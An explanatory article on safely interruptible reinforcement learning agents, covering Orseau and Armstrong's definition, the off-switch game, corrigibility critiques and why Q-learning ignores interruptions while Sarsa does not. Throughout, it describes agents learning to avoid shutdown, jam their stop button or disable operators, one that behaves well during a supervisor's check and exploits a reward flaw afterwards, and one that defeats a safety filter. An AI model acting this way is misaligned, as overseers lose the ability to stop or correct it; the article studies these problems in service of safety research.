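# Can a learning agent that is uncertain about its reward be interrupted without losing performance?

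## What interruptions do to a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that scores the result of an action, and the agent shifts towards actions that have scored well. People who supervise an agent sometimes have to step in, for example to stop a robot at the edge of a cliff, take the wheel of a self-driving car, or switch a machine off. An interruption is any outside intervention that replaces the agent's chosen action for one or more steps, or shuts the agent down.

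The agent keeps learning while people interrupt it, and interruptions change the rewards it collects. In its data, a reward lost to an interruption can look just like a reward lost to a poor action, so the agent may drift towards behaviour that keeps people from interrupting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility broadly, as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, with no way for the agent to tamper with the mechanism. A stop button that meets this standard today can still fail later if every press trains the agent to avoid being interrupted.

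### The warehouse robot

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes inside or go outside to carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so the owners give it a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone shuts it down and carries it back inside.

The robot's task is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) defines such a process by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. The robot has two states, *inside* and *outside*. It can sort or go out when it is inside, and can only carry a box in when it is outside. The reward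 function R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ….

Orseau and Armstrong's drawing of the task gives a reward of 0.6 for sorting, 0 for going outside and 1 for carrying a box in. If each arrow in the drawing takes one time step, a trip lasts two steps and averages 0.5 a step, so sorting would earn more even without rain and the interruptions would change nothing. The 0.6 works if a whole trip counts as one step, because fetching then earns 1 in dry weather and 0.5 with the rain. The calculations below keep the two-step trip and use 0.4 for sorting instead of the printed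 0.6, so that fetching is better in dry weather and sorting is better with the rain.

With that change, sorting earns 0.4 per step. Fetching earns 0 on the first step and 1 on the second, an average of 0.5, so a robot that nobody interrupts should fetch. When people carry it in on half of its trips, those trips earn 0 on both steps, and the average for fetching falls to 0.25, which is less than sorting earns.

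The comparison comes out the same with discounted returns. If γ = 0.9 and the robot starts inside, sorting forever is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4.00. Fetching forever gives a reward of 1 on every second step, so it is worth 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.74, and interruptions halve this to 2.37.

| What the robot always does | Nobody interrupts | People carry it in from the rain |
|---|---|---|
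| Sort | 0.4 per step (return 4.00) | 0.4 per step (return 4.00) |
| Fetch | 0.5 per step (return 4.74) | 0.25 per step (return 2.37) |

The reward for a box arrives one step late, so a robot with a discount factor γ below 2/3 would stay inside whatever the weather.

Many learning algorithms estimate action values, also known as Q-values, rather than comparing whole policies as in this table. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Without interruptions, the best policy is to fetch. Going outside then has a Q-value of 4.74, and sorting one box before going back to fetching has 4.66. With interruptions, the best policy is to sort. Sorting then has a Q-value of 4.00, and a single trip outside followed by sorting has 3.69. An agent that picks the action with the highest value acts on these gaps even though they are small.

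The robot starts out knowing none of these numbers and has to estimate them from experience. About fifty of every hundred trips outside end with no reward, and an algorithm that averages over all the trips will lower its estimate of the value of going outside. That estimate accurately describes what happens to the robot, but the agent is treating the human interventions as part of the task, when, as Orseau and Armstrong put it, they ought to be external to it. Deleting the trips cut short by rain would happen to work in this warehouse, because the remaining trips average 0.5, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that deletion is likely to introduce its own bias.

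Staying indoors is a fairly harmless way to avoid an interruption. Suppose the robot could instead spend one step, for no reward, jamming its own stop button so that nobody could carry it in afterwards. It would then fetch at full value from the next step on, making the plan worth 0.9 × 4.74 = 4.26, more than the 4.00 for sorting. If jamming took two steps, the plan would be worth 3.84 and the robot would go on sorting. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes the same incentive in agents that lose reward when a trial ends early. Such an agent can learn that disabling the kill switch, or the human operator, is part of optimal behaviour.

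The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If the person who carries the robot in also brought three boxes, and the counter credited them to the robot, the robot would get more reward from a rainy trip than from a dry one. An agent in that position learns to seek interruptions, which is no better, since it may misbehave to cause them.

Of the two classic learning algorithms in this field, Q-learning can avoid the bias from interruptions entirely, but the standard form of Sarsa does not. Much depends on whether the data record the action the agent intended or the one it executed after someone intervened.

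### Two kinds of performance

Suppose two robots have been trained in the rainy country, and one fetches while the other sorts. The table gives two different answers to the question of which robot performs better, and much confusion about interruptible agents comes from treating those answers as the same.

Each robot has a base policy, the learned behaviour it would follow if nobody interrupted it. Uninterrupted performance is the reward this policy would earn if interruptions stopped. The fetching robot does better on this measure, since it would earn 0.5 per step and the sorting robot 0.4. Performance under interruption is the reward a robot actually earns while interruptions continue, and here the sorting robot does better, at 0.4 per step against 0.25.

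Whether people can interrupt a learning agent without loss of performance depends on which performance is meant. The answer can be yes for the agent's performance when nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, roughly, its base policy tends towards what would be optimal without interruptions, however often people interrupt it during learning. They prove that some agents have this property under stated conditions. The guarantee is about the long run, so interruptions could still slow learning.

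A learning agent generally loses performance while it is subject to interruptions. Interruptions cut the fetching robot's reward from 0.5 to 0.25 per step. The robot could recover 0.15 of that loss by switching to sorting, but safe interruptibility forbids exactly this adaptation. It cannot recover the rest as long as people keep carrying it in.

Orseau and Armstrong give a second example, with γ = 0.5 and two states, in which the two measures favor different policies. In the starting state, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action a gives 1 and moves it to the other state, where a keeps giving 1. People interrupt the agent only in that other state, by forcing action b, which gives 0 there and returns the agent to the start. An agent that always chooses a has a return of 2 without interruptions. Its return falls to 1.6 if it obeys each interruption with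 probability one half, and falls further as that probability rises, reaching 1.33 if it always obeys. An agent that always chooses b in the starting state is never interrupted, so its return is 1.8 in either case. This is 0.2 lower than the first agent's return without interruptions, but higher than the first agent's return when it obeys at least half of them.

Langlois and Everitt observed a similar loss in trained agents. In one of their simulated tasks, a supervisor aborted the run whenever a check showed that the agent would exploit a flaw in the reward. The algorithms that ignored interventions tried the exploit anyway, so the supervisor caught them consistently throughout training and they collected little reward. A method that searched directly for the most rewarding policy collected much more by behaving well during the check and exploiting the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt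 consider the agents that collected little reward arguably preferable, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Which measure should count depends on what the interruptions are for. If people override a car only during training, to keep it from driving off the road, then its uninterrupted performance matters, because it will later drive alone and should not have learned to rely on a rescue. If the rain and the rescues are permanent, the warehouse owners might reasonably prefer the robot that sorts. But letting the robot adapt is risky because nothing in its reward separates staying indoors from jamming the button, and with the numbers above, a robot that could do either would jam the button.

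### Two senses of uncertainty about reward

Any reinforcement learner is uncertain about its reward in a weak sense. The robot doesn't know at first that carrying in a box from outside gives a reward of 1, and it learns this by doing it. The reward function is fixed, the reward signal is accurate, and more samples reduce the uncertainty. A rescue in the rain adds one more sample, a reward of 0.

Giving such an agent an explicit probability distribution over possible reward functions need not change its behaviour. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note the well-known result that, in a Markov decision process, an agent that replaces the distribution with its average acts exactly as before. A robot that gives even odds to a box being worth 0.6 or 1.4 behaves like a robot that is certain the box is worth 1. This holds only if the agent cannot learn anything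 more about its reward function. They argue that an off switch breaks this condition, because a person who presses it reveals something about the reward function.

In the stronger sense of reward uncertainty, the agent holds a probability distribution over possible reward functions and treats human behaviour as evidence about which one is true. The number on the counter may differ from the true reward, perhaps because the owners wrote "1 per box" and forgot that water ruins the motors.

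Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, explain what an interruption can teach an agent that is uncertain about its reward. A person with an off switch chooses between letting the agent finish what it was about to do and making it do nothing for the rest of the time. If people choose more or less sensibly, pressing the switch is evidence that doing nothing was better than the agent's plan. The agent should then lower its estimate of the value of that plan, and of similar plans in future.

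Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose the robot thinks the rain is 80% likely to be harmless and 20% likely to be ruinous. Fetching a box in the rain is worth 1 if the rain is harmless and a net −1 if it is ruinous, so the expected value of a trip is 0.6. Suppose also that people would rescue the robot on three rainy trips out of four if the rain were ruinous, and on one in four, perhaps from excessive caution, if it were harmless. A rescue is then three times as likely if the rain is ruinous, so by Bayes' rule one rescue moves the odds that the rain is harmless from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3. The expected value of a rainy trip drops to 0.14. After a second rescue the odds are 4 to 9 and the expected value is −0.38, so the robot should stop going out in the rain even if nobody is around to fetch it.

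An ordinary learner can also end up indoors, but for a different reason, and this affects whether it has an incentive to jam the stop button. A rescue reduces the ordinary learner's reward, and jamming the button recovers that reward. An agent with a belief over rewards learns from a rescue and usually benefits from it too, because the rescue cuts short a trip that was probably a bad idea. If it jammed the button, it would lose both the information and the benefit. This all depends on the person having reasons for pressing the button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person switching the robot off with a bolt of lightning, which may do so just as surely but tells the robot nothing about what anyone wants.

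*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result assumes an agent that already tries to maximise the human's utility, and that building such an agent is a difficult open problem.

An agent that is unsure of its reward should learn from an interruption, but an unbiased learner must not learn to avoid one. Orseau and Armstrong do not face this conflict because they assume that the operator has designed a correct reward function. If "1 per box" is correct in all weather, the robot can learn nothing about the reward from a rescue and should ignore it. Without this assumption, the measure of performance also changes, because a rescue that lowers the robot's reward by 1 according to the counter may prevent a loss of 1 in the true reward.

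### Where the problem came from

Alan Turing mentioned the idea of controlling a thinking machine by turning off its power in a 1951 radio address. In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the standard reason to doubt that this would be easy. Almost any goal is harder for a machine to reach when it is off, so a machine could resist being turned off even without a survival instinct.

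In 2015 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested giving the agent compensatory rewards, which make up for what it loses from a single interruption and so remove its motive to avoid the interruption. The same year Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Armstrong published a paper on corrigibility, their word for an agent's readiness to let its makers correct it. *Corrigibility Transformation* lists their requirements: the agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, should neither prevent nor cause the press, should pass these traits on to any new agents it creates, and should otherwise pursue its goal as usual. Soares and his colleagues used Armstrong's idea to make a large class of agents indifferent to a future change of their goals. But as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret it, this approach at best produces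 a robot with no preference between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

Armstrong then worked with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind to extend the work from a single change of goals to repeated interruptions of an agent that is still learning. They presented the result at a machine learning conference in June 2016. According to *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Armstrong was also affiliated, the corrigibility paper concerned agents that are indifferent when programmers change their final goals, while the new paper concerned agents that are indifferent when programmers override their everyday behaviour. In *The Off-Switch Game*, which followed that November, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped the assumption that the agent's reward is correct. In their model, the agent leaves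 the switch alone because it is uncertain about its objective.

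## The definition of safe interruptibility

When someone carries the warehouse robot in from the rain, the robot's data can record the event as "tried to carry a box, earned 0" or as "came inside empty-handed, earned 0". Enough entries of the first kind will lower the robot's estimate of the value of carrying boxes, but entries of the second kind won't change it because they describe a different action.

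Orseau and Armstrong base their definition on this difference. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not to its observations or rewards, so the agent seems to have decided by itself to act differently. On this view interruptions are not part of the environment, so the robot still earns 1 whenever it carries a box, and fetching remains the best policy however often people step in. They say this solves half of the problem. The other half is to find learning rules that keep the imposed behaviour out of the agent's estimates.

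The approach works only if the interruption can be carried out through the agent's own actions. The robot, for example, needs an action for coming in empty-handed, which the original task lacks. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a test task in which an interruption holds the agent in one cell of a grid until the episode ends, whatever it tries to do. The paper notes that Orseau and Armstrong's solution instead relies on overriding the agent's action.

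### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function I takes the history h of the agent's actions and observations and returns a number from 0 to 1 that indicates whether an interruption should begin. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple version, in which I is 1 when the agent observes that the stop button is down and 0 when it is up. I could also be 1 whenever a robot's sensors indicate that it is at the edge of a cliff. The obedience probability θₜ is the chance that the agent complies at step t. The interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ is the behaviour the agent follows when it complies, such as backing away from the cliff or stopping all movement.

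Together they turn any base policy π into an interruptible policy INT(π):

INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h)

Here π(a | h) is the probability that the policy π picks action a after history h. If someone presses the button while the robot is outside and θ is 0.9, the robot comes in with probability 0.9 and keeps fetching with probability 0.1. When nobody presses the button, I is 0 and the robot follows its base policy. The robot draws again at random at each step, so at θ = 0.9 it obeys every step of a ten-step interruption only about 35% of the time.

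θ and I describe what the agent does once someone has pressed the button or sent a digitally signed message, so they are part of the agent. Orseau and Armstrong warn against reading θ as the chance that a person presses the button. A person's habits with the button would be facts about the environment, which an agent could learn and plan around.

Langlois and Everitt later generalised the scheme. In their model, a function P(a | π, s) gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. Orseau and Armstrong's mixture is one such function. Others can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internals before letting it act, a defective motor, or errors introduced when engineers compress a network to fit its hardware.

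### Two meanings of "optimal"

The optimal policy, π*, has the highest expected return if nobody ever interrupts the agent. The int-optimal policy is the base policy π that maximises the expected return of INT(π), so it is the best base policy if the interruption scheme stays in force. In the warehouse, the optimal policy is to fetch, while the int-optimal policy is to sort, or to jam the button if the robot can do that in one step.

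Orseau and Armstrong choose π* as the learning target instead of the int-optimal policy, because learning the latter produces agents that avoid interruptions. They grant that the int-optimal policy looks like the right thing to learn, since an agent that follows it collects the most reward under the conditions it really faces.

### What has to converge

Textbook convergence results assume that the agent can keep revisiting every state and trying every action. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a definition that also covers environments where a mistake can be permanent. A robot that has driven off a cliff will never match the returns of one that hasn't, however much it has learned since. Orseau and Armstrong therefore compare policies from the same point in the same history. Let Vₜ(ρ, π) be the expected return from step t onwards if the agent follows policy ρ before step t and π from then on.

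A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

Vₜ(π, π*) − Vₜ(π, π) → 0 as t → ∞.

In words, let the best policy take over from wherever the agent has got to, and measure how much better it would do from there. That advantage has to vanish as the agent gains experience. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average advantage over all steps so far vanishes:

(1/t) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ [Vₖ(π, π*) − Vₖ(π, π)] → 0 as t → ∞.

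Some agents have to explore forever and can meet only the weak condition. For example, an agent's gap to the best policy might be 0.2 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zero at all other steps. The gap keeps returning to 0.2, so it does not converge to zero. But its average is about 0.002 over the first 1,024 steps and approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

Safe interruptibility applies the same comparison to an agent that people interrupt while it learns. A base policy π is safely interruptible in the strong sense if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ, there is some sequence of θₜ tending to 1 for which, with probability 1,

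Vₜ(INT(π), π*) − Vₜ(INT(π), π) → 0 as t → ∞.

This must hold in every environment of the class under study, and the weak sense again replaces the gap with its average. The history comes from INT(π), because people interrupt the agent up to step t, but the value is that of π alone, as if the interruptions then stopped permanently. Armstrong (2016) called this property "safe policy change" and corrigibility "safe value change" in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, three months before the paper appeared.

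An agent that always obeys the button in some situation never learns what else it could have done there, which can keep it from ever reaching the best policy. So θ must stay below 1 for a while, and how fast it may rise depends on how the agent explores. But θ must also tend to 1, so that people can eventually rely on the button. If θ could stay at 0, any agent that learns well would satisfy the definition by ignoring the button.

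### The proof that adapting to interruptions fails the test

Orseau and Armstrong's first two theorems apply the definition to the two kinds of optimal policy. Theorem 7 states that π* is safely interruptible in the strong sense, for any θ, I and πᴵᴺᵀ. The proof is one line because the gap between π* and itself is always zero. In practice, developers could use this result by training an agent without interruptions, freezing its policy, and adding the interruption scheme afterwards. The definition is needed for agents that keep learning while people interrupt them.

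According to Theorem 8, the int-optimal policy is not safely interruptible in general, even in the weak sense. The proof uses the two-state task from the previous section, with γ = 0.5. In that task, action b earns a safe 0.9, while action a earns 1 but leads to a state where people can force the agent back to the start for no reward.

The optimal policy always chooses a, and is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. If the agent obeys interruptions with θ of at least 0.5, the first step still earns 1. The second step earns 1 with probability 1 − θ, which adds at most 0.25 after discounting. All later steps together would add only 0.5 even if nobody interrupted again, so the total is at most 1.75. The exact value is lower because people keep interrupting, and solving for it gives 4/(2 + θ).

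Always choosing b in the starting state is worth 1.8, whatever θ is. This beats 1.75, so for θ of 0.5 or more it is the int-optimal policy. (By the exact formula, it is already ahead once θ exceeds 2/9.)

Suppose that the interruptions stop. After any number of steps, the int-optimal agent is still in the starting state and still choosing b, which leaves it 0.2 short of the optimal policy. Neither the gap nor its average ever shrinks. Choosing a different sequence of θ doesn't help, because every permitted sequence tends to 1 and so eventually stays above 0.5.

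The agent fails even though nobody has ever interrupted it. A supervisor who checked only the interruption log would find it empty and could easily mistake that for good behaviour.

The example also shows that safe interruptibility can reduce performance under interruption. When θ is close to 1, an agent that keeps choosing a loses about 26% of what it could have earned under interruption, while the int-optimal agent would lose 10% if the interruptions ceased. Orseau and Armstrong's definition rules out the 10% loss but allows the 26% one. It would allow a larger loss too, because it does not depend on the reward that the agent collects under interruption.

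### A guarantee about the limit

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how human overrides affect an agent's incentives, describes the guarantee as "algorithm-specific and asymptotic", in contrast to a general property that any deployed agent would have. The criticism is fair, since the definition sets no deadline. An agent that loses its bias after a billion steps satisfies it just as well as one that loses it after ten. People who want to know whether a particular robot will resist them on a given day need a bound on how fast the gap closes, which the definition does not provide.

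The definition also assumes that the agent can reach an optimum. El Mhamdi and colleagues object that this assumption fails when several agents learn side by side, because the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and most algorithms are not guaranteed to reach an optimum. Their example is two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars and reduces their rewards. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam no longer dares to brake even when there is snow on the road. According to El Mhamdi and colleagues, giving each car a learning algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own would not prevent this, because Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's.

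Their replacement, dynamic safe interruptibility, sets two conditions, neither of which mentions an optimum. First, agents must still try every action in every state infinitely often for some sequence of θ that tends to 1. Second, given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the next update to those estimates must not depend on θ. This definition is easier to check because it concerns single updates instead of the final policy. It is also weaker in one respect, because interruptions can still make some situations come up more often than others. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that, where learning could settle in several places, this may make it more likely to settle in one of them.

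Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work assumed an agent that perceives its environment perfectly. They show that when a third party can create dangerous situations, designers must trade off the probability that the agent follows the optimal policy in the limit against the probability that it escapes the danger.

Langlois and Everitt show that an agent that ignores changes to its own actions will also fail to detect and avoid damage to itself. For example, a robot that learns as if its commands always took effect has no incentive to avoid wearing out a motor.

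The optimal policy in the definition is optimal only for the reward that the designers wrote down. Orseau and Armstrong assume that this reward is correct, but interruptions are useful even then. People may need to stop a half-trained robot before it does something irreversible, get it out of a delicate situation, or borrow it for a job that earns it no reward. If the reward is wrong, an agent can satisfy the definition by converging on the wrong behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who drop the assumption, call the two lines of work complementary. They study when the optimal policy lets a person switch the agent off, while Orseau and Armstrong study when switching the agent off does not disturb its learning of that policy.

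### Interruptions the agent should prepare for

Some interruptions are known in advance. Orseau and Armstrong give the examples of an agent that people interrupt every night at 2 am for one hour and an agent that receives notice of a particular interruption. In these cases, the agent should not resist, and it should also arrange its current tasks so that the interruption does as little harm as possible.

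A safely interruptible agent has no reason to do this. Suppose each step in the warehouse takes a minute. At 1:59 the robot should stay in and sort a box, so the halt doesn't leave it outdoors for an hour. But if no halt were coming, going out would be worth 4.74 and sorting one box first 4.66. The safely interruptible robot acts on those values and goes out. An int-optimal robot would take the halt into account, but it would also jam the button if that earned more reward. The assumption that no interruption will ever come again removes both the motive to jam the button and the motive to prepare for a halt. Orseau and Armstrong concede that scheduled interruptions "may require a completely different solution".

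A fixed schedule also conflicts with the condition on θ. If the robot obeyed every night, it would never learn what it could achieve in the warehouse between 2 and 3 am. If θ stays below 1 so that the robot can learn this, it will work through the halt on some nights. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes this as a potentially significant constraint on training.

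Safe interruptibility is also harder to test if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted. Leike and colleagues score their agents only on episodes without interruptions. They call this an imperfect approximation of the definition and note that it can fail when the agent has this knowledge.

### Whether the agent will keep the button working

MIRI welcomed the paper in June 2016 as a new approach to corrigibility, but described it as an attempt to formalise one piece of that idea. MIRI uses "corrigible" for an agent that recognises it is flawed or unfinished and helps the people who want to improve or replace it. A safely interruptible agent has no motive to get in their way, but it doesn't help them.

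In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 research agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the designs in the 2015 corrigibility paper and in Orseau and Armstrong's paper have "major shortcomings", which both papers discuss. They wanted a system whose objective people can switch, and which has no incentive to cause or prevent the switch, has an incentive to preserve its ability to switch objectives in future, and has reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the switching mechanism. They knew of no solution that met all three conditions.

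Safe interruptibility concerns a switch of policy rather than objective, but it can be judged by the same conditions. It does well at removing incentives to cause or prevent the switch, but it gives the agent no reason to preserve the means of switching. If the robot's shortest route ran over the cable of its stop button and the way round took one step longer, a safely interruptible robot would drive over the cable. It wouldn't be trying to break the button, but it gains nothing from keeping the button working, and the extra step would reduce its reward. Safe interruptibility also falls short on reasonable beliefs, because the agent acts as though nobody will interrupt it again, which is false for as long as people use the button.

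Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, made two further objections. First, he argued that the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does not stop an agent that foresees its first interruption from acting to prevent it. Second, he argued that a sufficiently advanced agent that knew about the code that makes it interruptible would have no reason to preserve that code.

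Yudkowsky's objection about foresight seems too strong as he states it. He describes the method as updating the agent after each interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. That sounds more like Armstrong's earlier compensatory rewards than the method in the 2016 paper, which does not change the rewards. The definition constrains the agent's whole policy, including its plans. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealised agent that learns and plans in any deterministic computable environment can satisfy the definition in the weak sense. They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down. An agent whose plans leave out all future interruptions won't act to prevent one, whether or not it has been interrupted before.

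Yudkowsky's point about the code is harder to answer. In his own summary, Armstrong assumes that every agent contains some code for changing its policy, and asks only what else the agent needs so that this code does not lead to misbehaviour. The definition likewise assumes that the interruption scheme stays in place. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that this approach works only if the states of the environment include neither the agent itself nor the shutdown signals. An agent that models its own circuits as part of the world can predict that a button press will change what its body does next. The interruption is then an event in its environment again, which Orseau and Armstrong set out to avoid.

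*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a definition for such agents that applies to goals instead of learned policies. Roughly, a goal is interruptible if it is corrigible and the chance that an update from the designers cuts an action short never changes which actions are best. The definition involves no learning and no limit, so an agent either has such a goal now or does not.

Opinions differ on whether the 2016 design by Orseau and Armstrong is seriously incomplete. Koen Holtman, who has proposed his own corrigibility method, considers it correct and more general than a later design by Armstrong that works in a particular case. He calls the 2015 corrigibility agent a failed attempt.

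Engineers can also protect the button separately from the learning rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges. This fits Orseau and Armstrong's scheme well enough, since a separate program wrapped around the learner can mix the policies. But a wrapper is not enough if the learner adapts to it. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

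## Which learning rules ignore interruptions

Q-learning meets Orseau and Armstrong's definition and standard Sarsa does not, because of a single term in the formulas that update their estimates. Both algorithms keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step, the agent has a record of the state s it was in, the action a it took there, the reward r it received and the state s′ it reached. It then moves the entry for s and a part of the way towards a target:

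Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α × target

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves toward the target, so with α = 0.1 it moves a tenth of the way. The target is the reward r plus the discounted value of continuing from s′. The agent hasn't yet experienced what follows s′, so it looks up that value in its table, which requires assuming some next action, a′.

### One term in the update

| Rule | Target for Q(s, a) | Next action a′ |
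|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) | The action with the highest entry in s′ |
| Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | The action that actually takes place in s′ |
| Safe Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | An action drawn from the base policy in s′ |

Sarsa is named for the five items it uses: state, action, reward, state, action. In Safe Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's variant, the agent draws an action from its base policy just for the update, and it need not take that action.

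Without interruptions, the three rules differ very little. A learner usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random to learn about actions it would otherwise neglect. The targets of Sarsa and Safe Sarsa include these random choices, while Q-learning's do not. As ε shrinks to zero, all three rules arrive at the same values.

When people interrupt the agent, the action it takes in s′ may be one they imposed. Sarsa uses the value of that action in its target, while Q-learning and Safe Sarsa use the value of an action the agent would have chosen itself.

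### The warehouse robot under each rule

In this version of the warehouse task, the robot can also come in empty-handed for a reward of 0, and people force it to do so on half of its trips. Sorting still earns 0.4, carrying a box in earns 1, and γ is 0.9.

Suppose the robot's table already has the correct values for a world without interruptions. Inside, going out has a value of 4.74 and sorting has 4.66. Outside, carrying a box in has a value of 5.26 and coming in empty-handed has 4.26. These differ by 1 because both actions lead back inside, but only carrying a box earns a reward.

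The robot now goes out, and someone brings it back in. The step from inside to outside earned 0, so the target for "going out" is 0.9 times the value of the next action. Q-learning uses the highest entry outside, which is 5.26 for carrying a box, and gets a target of 4.74, which leaves the entry for going out unchanged. Safe Sarsa draws an action from the base policy, almost always carrying a box, so it almost always gets the same target. Sarsa uses the action that took place, coming in empty-handed, so its target is 0.9 × 4.26 = 3.84. With a learning rate of 0.1, this one interruption lowers Sarsa's entry for going out from 4.74 to 4.65, just below the 4.66 for sorting.

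The second step of the trip does no harm under any of the rules, because the robot records the reward of 0 for coming in empty-handed.

If people keep interrupting half the trips, Sarsa's table settles at 3.69 for going out and 4.00 for sorting, so the Sarsa robot stays in. The 4.00 is the value of sorting forever. Carrying a box in before going back to sorting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.00 = 4.60, and coming in without one is worth 0.9 × 4.00 = 3.60. Half the trips end each way, so the average is 4.10, which one step of discounting reduces to 3.69. The Q-learning robot ends with the values it started with, 4.74 for going out and 4.66 for sorting, so it goes out.

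While the interruptions last, the Q-learning robot gets a return of 2.37 by going out as often as possible, about 41% less than the 4.00 it would get by staying in. If the interruptions stopped and neither robot changed its policy, the Sarsa robot would be the one losing return, because it would still earn 4.00, about 16% less than the 4.74 available.

Interruptions change a Sarsa robot's choices only if they are frequent enough to make fetching worth less than the alternative. Fetching is worth 4.74 multiplied by the share of trips that people don't interrupt, so its value falls below 4.00 once they interrupt more than about 16% of trips. If people brought the robot in on one trip in ten, it would eventually choose the same actions as the Q-learning robot, although its estimates would be lower.

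### Where the estimates settle

The proofs look at the average target, which removes the luck of individual steps. For Q-learning, the average target turns a table q into a new table Hq:

(Hq)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the states s′ that can follow. If two tables differ by at most d in every entry, their highest entries in any state also differ by at most d, so after one application of H the tables differ by at most γd. Applying H repeatedly therefore brings every starting table toward the same table Q*, which H leaves unchanged. With γ = 0.9, a table that differs from Q* by up to 1 differs by up to 0.9 after one application and up to 0.35 after ten. An agent that always takes the action with the highest entry in Q* is optimal when nobody interrupts it.

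The formula for H contains the rewards, the probabilities of moving between states and a maximum, but not the obedience probability θ, the initiation function I or the interruption policy. Interruptions affect which entries the agent updates and how often, but not the value each entry moves towards.

A real learner sees random samples instead of averages, so its learning rate must shrink at a suitable speed. The learning rates for each entry must have an infinite sum so that the agent can correct any initial error. Their squares must also have a finite sum so that the noise dies out. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit satisfies both conditions. The proof also needs a finite task in which every state can be reached from every other, bounded rewards, and an agent that never stops trying every action in every state. Under these conditions, Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense,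 provided its random exploration fades away (Orseau and Armstrong, Theorem 14).

For Sarsa, once exploration has faded, the average target is

R(s, a) + γ E[θ I(s′) × (average of q(s′, a′) under πᴵᴺᵀ) + (1 − θ I(s′)) maxₐ′ q(s′, a′)]

This formula includes the entire interruption scheme. Orseau and Armstrong prove that each application of it also shrinks the distance between any two tables by a factor of γ, apart from an error that vanishes with exploration. Sarsa is therefore as stable as Q-learning. It converges to the value each action has if the interruptions continue, and it learns the int-optimal policy.

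In the two-state task with γ = 0.5, an agent that takes the risky action a can be forced back to the start. When θ is close to 1, Sarsa's estimates approach 1.8 for the safe action b and 1.45 for a, so Sarsa chooses b forever. Orseau and Armstrong had already shown that this behaviour fails their definition.

In its update target, Safe Sarsa uses a next action drawn from the base policy instead of the one the agent executed. The average target is then R(s, a) + γ E[q(s′, a′)], where a′ is the drawn action. This is the same target ordinary Sarsa would have without interruptions. As exploration fades, the base policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, the target becomes Q-learning's, and the estimates converge to Q*.

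Orseau and Armstrong's result for an idealised planning agent relies on the same separation. The agent goes through a fixed list of all computable deterministic environments and follows the best plan for the first one that fits everything it has seen, with occasional bouts of random exploration. Each environment on the list predicts what the agent will observe after a given sequence of actions. An interruption changes the actions, but the true environment still predicts their consequences correctly, so no interruption can rule it out. The agent then plans on the assumption that it will carry out its own choices.

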